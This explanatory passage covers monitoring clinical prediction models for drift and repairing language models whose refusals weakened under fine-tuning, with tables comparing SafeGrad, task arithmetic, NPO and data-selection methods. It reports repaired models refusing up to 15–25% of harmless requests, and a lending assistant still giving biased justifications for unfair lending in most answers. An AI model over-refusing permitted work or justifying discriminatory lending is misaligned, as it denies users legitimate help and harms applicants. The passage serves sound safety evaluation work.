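Going back to an earlier version of a model can't solve every problem. Hellmeier and colleagues note that at least one large academic hospital had to switch off Epic's first sepsis model when COVID-19 arrived. The patients had changed rather than the model, so an earlier version would probably not have helped. A site needs a plan for working without the model as well as a saved copy of the previous version.

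### Drift alarms

After release, software can compare recent patients with an earlier reference group. In Guan and colleagues' notation, an alarm sounds when

δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε

The check compares P_ref, the distribution of inputs in the reference period, with P_cur, the current distribution. It raises an alarm when δ, the difference between them, exceeds ε, the limit the site has chosen. The check doesn't need outcome data, so it can raise an alarm within days. In the Toronto study, retraining after such an alarm worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule.

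An input alarm can detect an older mix of patients or a new laboratory machine, but it will miss a change in how the same inputs relate to outcomes. For example, if new guidelines change which patients count as having a disease, the measurements may look the same while the model's answers become wrong. Monitoring the model's outputs would not reveal the change either, because a fixed model's outputs depend only on its inputs. An alarm based on averages can also miss a single unreadable scan or impossible laboratory value, which may produce a confident wrong answer for one patient.

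A check can also raise an alarm when nothing important has changed. For example, a hospital may start seeing more young patients, and the model may work well for them. Davis and colleagues caution that a change in inputs may not call for an update until it affects accuracy in a way that matters to care. They suggest that hospitals also track new guidelines, software and data standards, because people can often anticipate these changes.

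According to Davis and colleagues, staff who use a model may notice that it is failing before a monitor does, or may find that an accurate model is no longer useful. Staff are more likely to interpret a strange result correctly if they know about a recent update. The American College of Surgeons' surgical risk calculator displays a banner that describes recent changes and invites users to report concerns.

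### Waiting for outcomes

Only outcomes can confirm that a model's accuracy has changed, and they arrive late. If a hospital updates a readmission model every 90 days, it can't know all the 30-day outcomes for patients discharged in the first month until day 60, when the version is already two-thirds of the way through its use. Some outcomes are never recorded. For example, Davis and colleagues acknowledge that Vanderbilt's records may miss readmissions to other hospitals. Treatment prompted by the model's alerts distorts other outcomes.

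Many hospitals compare the number of events with the number the model predicted, but this ratio can be 1, the ideal value, even when the predictions are badly wrong. For example, a model that gives 1,000 patients a risk of 5% and another 100 a risk of 50% predicts 50 events in each group. If 70 occur in the low-risk group and 30 in the high-risk group, the overall ratio is exactly 1, although the model underestimated risk in the first group and overestimated it in the second. Davis and colleagues recommend paying most attention to calibration near the threshold where staff make decisions.

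AUROC can miss such errors too, as it did with EuroSCORE. Guan and colleagues describe the same pattern in a nine-year study of models that predict sudden kidney injury.

### Ten false alarms from 200 sites

A vendor that monitors many sites will also get false alarms. If it tests 200 local versions that are all working properly, and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, about 10 will fail by chance in every round, or about 40 a year with quarterly tests.

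Now suppose four of the 200 versions have deteriorated and the test has an 80% chance of detecting each one. A typical round will produce about 3 true alarms and 10 false ones. Rolling back every version that fails would withdraw mostly sound models, but ignoring the alarms would leave the faulty ones in use.

A stricter test reduces false alarms but misses more real faults. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the vendor would see about one false alarm in five rounds, but the chance of detecting each faulty version would drop from 80% to around 30%. A better option is to test again on new patients after a first alarm. If both tests use the 5% rate, false alarms fall from 10 per round to about one every two rounds, and the chance of catching a faulty version is 64%. The second test takes time, so a site with a sudden and severe drop should pause the model before retesting.

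The problem is smaller at a single site, but twelve monthly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, still have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Testing several measures or groups of patients each month raises that chance.

### Repairing a fine-tuned language model

When a check shows that fine-tuning has weakened a language model's refusals, the site can choose another base model, return to the old version or try a repair. Nikkumbh and colleagues tested two repairs on Tiny Aya, the small multilingual model they had fine-tuned on harmless instructions. Both repairs used 47 of the base model's refusals to harmful requests.

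The simpler repair mixes those refusals into the training data, in either one copy or five. The other, SafeGrad, checks each training step against the refusals and removes the part that would weaken them. The table gives averages over two training runs. The task score runs from 1 to 7.

| Version | Korean answers to harmful requests that the guard flagged | Harmless English requests refused | Task score |
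|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.2% | 9.6% | 6.32 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.2% | 6.0% | 5.87 |
| SafeGrad | 8.9% | 9.8% | 5.87 |
| Refusals mixed in once | 8.4% | 14.8% | 5.90 |
| Refusals mixed in five times | 6.2% | 15.0% | 5.88 |

Mixing in five copies brought the flagged rate almost back to the base model's level, but the model then refused 15% of harmless English requests. With SafeGrad, more of the damage remained, but the model refused about as many harmless requests as the base model did. That advantage may not carry over to other models, since on IBM's Granite, SafeGrad raised refusals of harmless English requests from 9.6% to between 21.6% and 25.2%.

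Neither repair took much longer than ordinary fine-tuning, which needed about 78 minutes on a laptop. SafeGrad added around 14%, and the extra examples added a few minutes. The safety gains are less certain than they appear in the table, because no person read the repaired models' answers and the guard makes mistakes. It may favour answers that contain a standard refusal phrase, which mixing teaches the model to write. The requests behind the 47 refusals also came from the same collection as the test requests, although the team used no individual request in both.

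### Repairs compared

Seth and colleagues used SafeTune to compare several families of repair. The table gives the average refusal rate for three of them across seven sets of harmful requests. Task arithmetic subtracts a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and adds a fraction of the difference to the fine-tuned model's weights. SafeGrad requires the site to repeat the fine-tuning. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the already fine-tuned model to make harmful answers less likely.

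| Model and local data | Base model | Fine-tuned | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Task arithmetic takes seconds and was enough when fine-tuning had done little damage, but the slower methods did better when the damage was severe. Most of the repaired models refused more harmful requests than the base model had, so the repairs did more than restore the original behaviour. The average counts only harmful requests, so a site would also need to test harmless ones before treating a 99% refusal rate as an improvement.

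Other methods did worse. Seven that add safety constraints during training barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and failed to transfer between model families. Another repair, SCRUB, reduced a model's score on school mathematics problems to zero. Each combination was run only once, so small differences between the successful methods mean little.

The strength at which a repair is applied matters as much as the method. When the team applied task arithmetic at full strength to its clinical assistant, refusals of harmful requests fell to 13.5% and the medical exam score fell to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. At a fifth of full strength, refusals on the HarmBench test rose from 57.5% to 72.0% and the exam score stayed at about 50%. SafeMerge, which combines weights layer by layer, also raised refusals to 72.0% and scored 53.1% on the exam. Both refusal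 rates were still well below the model's 87.0% before fine-tuning.

A repair can also improve results on general tests without fixing the site's own problem. The team repaired its lending assistant's weights and then steered the model's internal activity as it generated answers. Its refusal rate on general tests rose to 97.5%, above the base model's 91.5%, but 83.3% of its answers to the unfair-lending prompts still contained a biased justification, compared with 66.7% before fine-tuning.

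The choice of repair also depends on what a site can access. Patching requires the model's weights, and repeating the fine-tuning with SafeGrad requires the original training data. Seth and colleagues did not test whether a repair survives further fine-tuning, so a site that updates its model every quarter should test refusals again after each update, even if it repaired the previous version.

### Choosing training data that causes less drift

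A site may be able to avoid some of the damage by choosing which examples to train on. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, start with three sets of data: a large pool of possible training examples, a small set that represents the task, and a reference set of prompts on which the model's answers should stay the same. They then look for the change in weights, Δθ, that most improves the task within a fixed budget of drift:

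maximise −gᵀΔθ, subject to ½ΔθᵀFΔθ ≤ ρ and ‖Δθ‖ ≤ ε

The vector g is the gradient of the task error, so −gᵀΔθ is the expected improvement from a change Δθ in the weights. The matrix F measures how strongly each change in the weights affects the answers to the reference prompts. The drift budget is ρ, and ε limits the overall size of the change. When both limits apply, the best change points in the direction −(F + αI)⁻¹g, where I is the identity matrix and the budget determines α.

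Suppose two directions would improve the task equally, but one causes 25 times as much drift (F values of 25 and 1). With α set to 1, the method moves 1/26 of a unit in the high-drift direction for every 1/2 unit in the other, so it moves 13 times as far in the low-drift direction. It then selects the training examples whose combined effect comes closest to that change.

Jung and colleagues used the method to choose a quarter of 2,000 medical exam questions for training a model with 7 billion weights. Accuracy on a different medical exam rose by 1.5 points, compared with 3.3 points for a random quarter and 3.9 for the best of the other selection methods. But the model's score on a truthfulness test fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 6.2 to 8.3 for the other methods. A hospital would have to decide whether keeping more of the model's truthfulness was worth giving up more than half of the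 medical gain.

The trade-off is sometimes smaller. In a coding experiment, the model trained with SAFE-DRIFT gained 13.2 points on programming problems, almost as much as with random selection, and had the smallest average change on a test of stereotypes. That change varied widely over three runs, so it is weaker evidence than the programming gain. In the same setting, SAFE-DRIFT improved programming more and caused less measured drift than selection methods that also replayed 10% or 20% of reference data during training.

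The method protects only what the reference set represents. The main experiments used tests of bias, truthfulness, mathematics and general knowledge, so they don't show how well it would preserve refusals. To preserve refusals, a site would need to include harmful requests in the reference set, in every language its staff and customers use, and then test the fine-tuned model on requests that are not in the set.
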